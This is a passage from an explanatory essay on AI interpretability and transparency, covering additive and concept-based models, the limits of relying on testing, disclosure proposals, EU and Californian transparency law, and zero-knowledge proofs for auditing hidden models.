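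Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, tested a new additive model with terms for pairs of variables on 300 tables. It ranked 11th of 29 models at predicting numbers and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. To imitate unfamiliar cases, they also removed a whole region of the data from training and used it as the test. The additive model's performance fell less than that of LightGBM, a leading tree-based method, on 18 of 22 tables. Its average advantage was 0.25 in R², a measure of how much of the variation a model accounts for, but two tables contributed more than half of this, and the median advantage was 0.12.

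This is encouraging for a hospital whose next patients will differ from its previous ones. But the new model has a term for every pair of inputs, so for the pneumonia data a doctor would have to check all 1,035 pair graphs instead of 10. Koike (2026) argues in *BAM* that the individual curves and maps learned by popular additive methods are also often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or compare with medical knowledge. Koike's alternative restricts every pair term to a single smooth hill. On six tables, it was about as accurate as ordinary additive models and nearly as accurate as those with unrestricted pair terms.

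Besides any loss of accuracy, simpler models can require more computing time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 tables and finds that those designed to produce especially compact models take much longer to train.

*Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models remain competitive on tabular data, particularly small datasets, but lose accuracy where higher-order interactions dominate, meaning that the answer depends on how three or more inputs combine. For example, no sum of terms that each use only one or two inputs can determine whether an odd number of three switches are on.

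### Images and language

Researchers have tried to make image networks base their answers on named concepts. In a concept bottleneck model that identifies birds, one part estimates properties such as wing colour and beak shape, and a second part identifies the bird from those estimates alone. Rudin and colleagues maintain that several designs make image networks much more interpretable without losing accuracy, but *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that the restriction often reduces accuracy. Designers can recover some of the lost accuracy by adding unnamed neurons that bypass the concepts, but nobody can say what those neurons contribute to the answer.

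The evidence is weakest for language. *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey from January 2026, describes models built to be interpretable as typically worse than opaque ones on large, complex tasks. In August, Guide Labs presented a stronger candidate, Steerling-8B, in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026). Just before choosing a token, the model passes its calculation through a layer of named concepts, and the contributions to each token's score add up exactly to that score, as in an additive model. The company compiled a library of more than 33,000 concepts to train the model.

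Steerling-8B's benchmark results were within about 10% of the average for open models of similar size, which had used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. As the models grew, the penalty for adding the concept layer stayed about the same and the concepts became easier to understand. But part of each word's score still comes from a remainder not tied to any named concept, and an ordinary transformer decides which concepts are present. A user can therefore see that the concept "contract law" raised a word's score without knowing why the model activated that concept.

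A bank or hospital working with data in tables should try an additive model first, and use a less clear one only with good reason. For translating letters or finding tumours in scans, no model that people can follow from input to output is yet as accurate as a neural network.

### Relying on tests

For such tasks, Weller suggests that society may settle for testing, as it does with aircraft autopilots. Understanding how a self-driving car works is a means to safety, and most people would choose a safer car over one that is better understood. Developers could also spend years on understanding the car that might be better spent on preventing accidents. If a car passes its safety tests and accidents are extremely rare, Weller thinks it may make sense to allow it on the road without full transparency.

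Aviation regulators rely on flight tests, but they also expect manufacturers to trace safety-critical software back to written requirements. Nobody can do this for weights that an automatic procedure has set, so the comparison with autopilots is weaker than it looks.

In *Living with Uncertainty*, Uwe Peters, a philosopher at Utrecht University, defends opaque systems in science on different grounds. He is replying to Inkeri Koskinen, who holds that science depends on trust between researchers. On Koskinen's view, a scientist who uses an opaque program to classify data can't take informed responsibility for how the program classifies it, so colleagues have no rational basis for trusting the result.

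Peters answers that human minds are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan might explain her diagnosis by pointing to plaques in a particular region and mentioning her training and record of accurate diagnoses. She can't prove that nothing else influenced her, because people don't have full access to their own reasoning. If trust required complete knowledge of how someone reached a conclusion, nobody could trust any scientist. Empirical science also carries some risk of error in every case, because it draws general conclusions from incomplete evidence.

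Koskinen sees no parity here because scientists can publicly give other researchers what they need to evaluate a conclusion, whereas current explanation methods only offer rationalisations after the fact. Peters replies that the neuroradiologist may be rationalising too, and that developers can test an explanation, for example by masking the part of a scan that a heat-map highlights and checking whether the network's accuracy falls.

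Peters argues that developers need more than a good test record. They should also work with experts in the field, monitor the system in use, and provide explanations that are sufficiently faithful to how it works. These requirements make the position more plausible, but the last one makes testing less of a substitute for understanding, because checking whether an explanation is faithful requires some knowledge of the network's internals.

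The comparison with humans has another weakness. A patient who doubts one doctor can ask further questions or see another doctor with different training. If a thousand hospitals use the same network, they all get the same mistakes, and consulting another copy doesn't provide an independent second opinion.

Testing requires many trials to rule out rare failures. The United States has roughly one road death for every 80 million miles driven. By the 3/n rule, a self-driving car would have to cover about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Strictly speaking, the developer would have to repeat the test after every software update that changes how the car drives.

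Conditions can also change, sometimes because people start to use the model. Reading the model revealed the asthma mistake, which ordinary testing would have missed even with more patients from the same hospitals. The test patients came from the same source as the training patients, and those with asthma survived more often in both groups, so a model that rated them as low-risk would have scored better than one that didn't. The danger would have appeared only once hospitals started sending such patients home.

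Good test results are also little use to a person who wants to contest a decision. If a lender's model is right about 98% of applicants, a refused applicant doesn't know whether they are among the other 2%. They need to know what counted against them so that they can point out errors, such as a debt that belongs to someone else with the same name. De Laat notes that since 2003, American law has required credit bureaus to tell consumers, on request, the key factors that lowered their score.

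Rudin and colleagues accept that an interpretable model isn't necessary for some uses, such as choosing advertisements or outlining the heart's chambers in a scan, where a doctor can check the result. Testing is most convincing in cases like these, because people can recognise and correct mistakes before they do much harm.

### Who learns what, and who benefits

Neither the pneumonia patient nor the refused borrower needs a copy of the model. Weller's list of purposes helps to work out what each group does need. It also separates the audience for an explanation from the people who benefit from it:

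| Purpose | Audience | Beneficiary |
|---|---|---|
| Find faults and improve the system | Developer | Society |
| Anticipate what the system will do | User | Society |
| Understand its strengths and limits | General public | Society |
| Check or challenge one decision | Person affected | Society |
| Trace a decision in detail, for instance after a crash | Regulator or other expert | Society |
| Monitor and test safety | Safety testers | Society |
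| Feel comfortable enough to keep using the system | User | Deployer |
| Take some action, such as buying a product | User | Deployer |

A deployer is the organisation that offers the system to users. Weller expects the first six kinds of transparency to be broadly good for society if the explanations are faithful, meaning they don't hide important details.

An explanation given for the deployer's benefit may work even if it is empty. Weller cites a 1978 experiment in which researchers tried to jump the queue for a library photocopier. When they simply asked, 60% of people let them go first. When they added the empty reason "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, about as many as when they said they were in a rush. The empty reason made no difference when the researcher had 20 pages to copy instead of five, so people may be harder to fool when more is at stake. A deployer can also mislead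 people by choosing which true explanation to give. For example, a lender might tell an applicant that their short credit history counted against them but not mention that their postcode did too.

De Laat would give oversight bodies full access to the data and the model but normally keep both from the public, at least for now. People affected by a decision would get an explanation of it. De Laat also wants developers to prefer interpretable models, even if they are somewhat less accurate, because an oversight body could do little more with an uninterpretable model than check its error rate.

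Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem*, allow much less secrecy. They treat organisations that make decisions with algorithms as agents of the public with their own interests. Outsiders can't tell whether a company that cites trade secrets or the risk of gaming is sincere, so courts and regulators shouldn't accept such claims without scrutiny.

Cofone and Strandburg would start with what they call an error profile, which records how often a system makes each kind of mistake and for whom. Suppose a benefits agency's fraud detector wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants in one group and 8% in another. Publishing these two numbers doesn't help anyone commit fraud or copy the software. Under their proposal, the agency would have to disclose more unless it could justify the difference. The next step might be to show the code to a regulator but not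 to the public.

Neither proposal would automatically give competitors the code. They differ mainly in what the public gets and who must justify secrecy. De Laat's arrangement depends heavily on the oversight body, which may lack expertise or grow too close to the industry. If the public can see the error profile, journalists and researchers can notice when a regulator has overlooked something.

Staged disclosure works best when someone can find out afterwards what the right decision was. A lender learns whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. It can still report how many people it refuses in each group, though a difference between groups may have a legitimate cause.

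### What the law requires

Current European and Californian rules require limited disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that offers a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, must publish a summary of the content used to train it. This duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. In the official template, companies must name the main public datasets and the most heavily used websites, but not individual works.

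Regulators can see more than the public. Developers must prepare technical documentation about a model's design, training and testing, and provide it to the EU's AI Office on request. Some open-source models are exempt from the documentation requirement, but not from the public summary. Officials who receive such information must protect trade secrets, including source code.

EU data protection law gives individuals a separate right to an explanation of certain automated decisions. In one case, a phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to an explanation, in terms she could understand, of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to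 a court or regulator, which decides how much the person may see.

Two California laws took effect on 1 January 2026. AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data, including its sources and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material. Elon Musk's xAI challenged it in court, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Developers may redact trade secrets from what they publish, but they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the unredacted version for five years.

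None of these laws requires a company to publish its weights or training data, so Vilone and Longo's warning about a law that makes everything visible to end users doesn't apply here.

Most companies also disclose little voluntarily. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scored 13 companies in December 2025. The average was about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although some of the questions and companies had changed. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. IBM sells AI to other businesses, so its score suggests that other companies could disclose much more and still compete.

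### Proofs about a hidden model

With limited disclosure, the public still has to trust whoever has seen the model. Zero-knowledge proofs could reduce this need. They are a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. For a neural network, the procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The company publishes a commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the weights. Nobody can recover the weights from it, and the company can't later switch to different weights without being caught.
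2. An auditor supplies an input. The company runs the model and returns the output, along with a proof that the committed weights produced it.
3. The auditor checks the proof without seeing the weights or repeating the whole calculation.

The check can be short because many of these systems turn the calculation into polynomials. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is a billion and the auditor picks one of 2⁶⁴ possible points at random, a false calculation has less than one chance in ten billion of passing.

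A company could repeat this for every question in a test to prove that its secret model answers 93% of them correctly. It would have to commit to the weights before seeing the questions, since otherwise it could tune the model to those questions. A lender could use the same method to prove that it applied one model to every applicant.

Producing the proofs is slow. The 2024 zkLLM paper reports that proving one run of a 13-billion-weight language model took just under 15 minutes, although the proof was smaller than a typical photograph. At that speed, a test with 1,000 questions would take about ten days. A 2025 system, zkGPT, needed less than 25 seconds for GPT-2, but that model has about a hundredth as many weights.

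A proof of this kind covers only the stated property. A company could prove that its tumour detector is 95% accurate on scans from old machines without showing how it performs on new ones. Patients would also need to know that the hospital uses the model the auditor tested, and confirming this would take a separate proof for each scan. At 15 minutes per proof, a service that answers a million questions a day would need more than 10,000 machines for the proofs alone, so checking a random sample of answers is more realistic.
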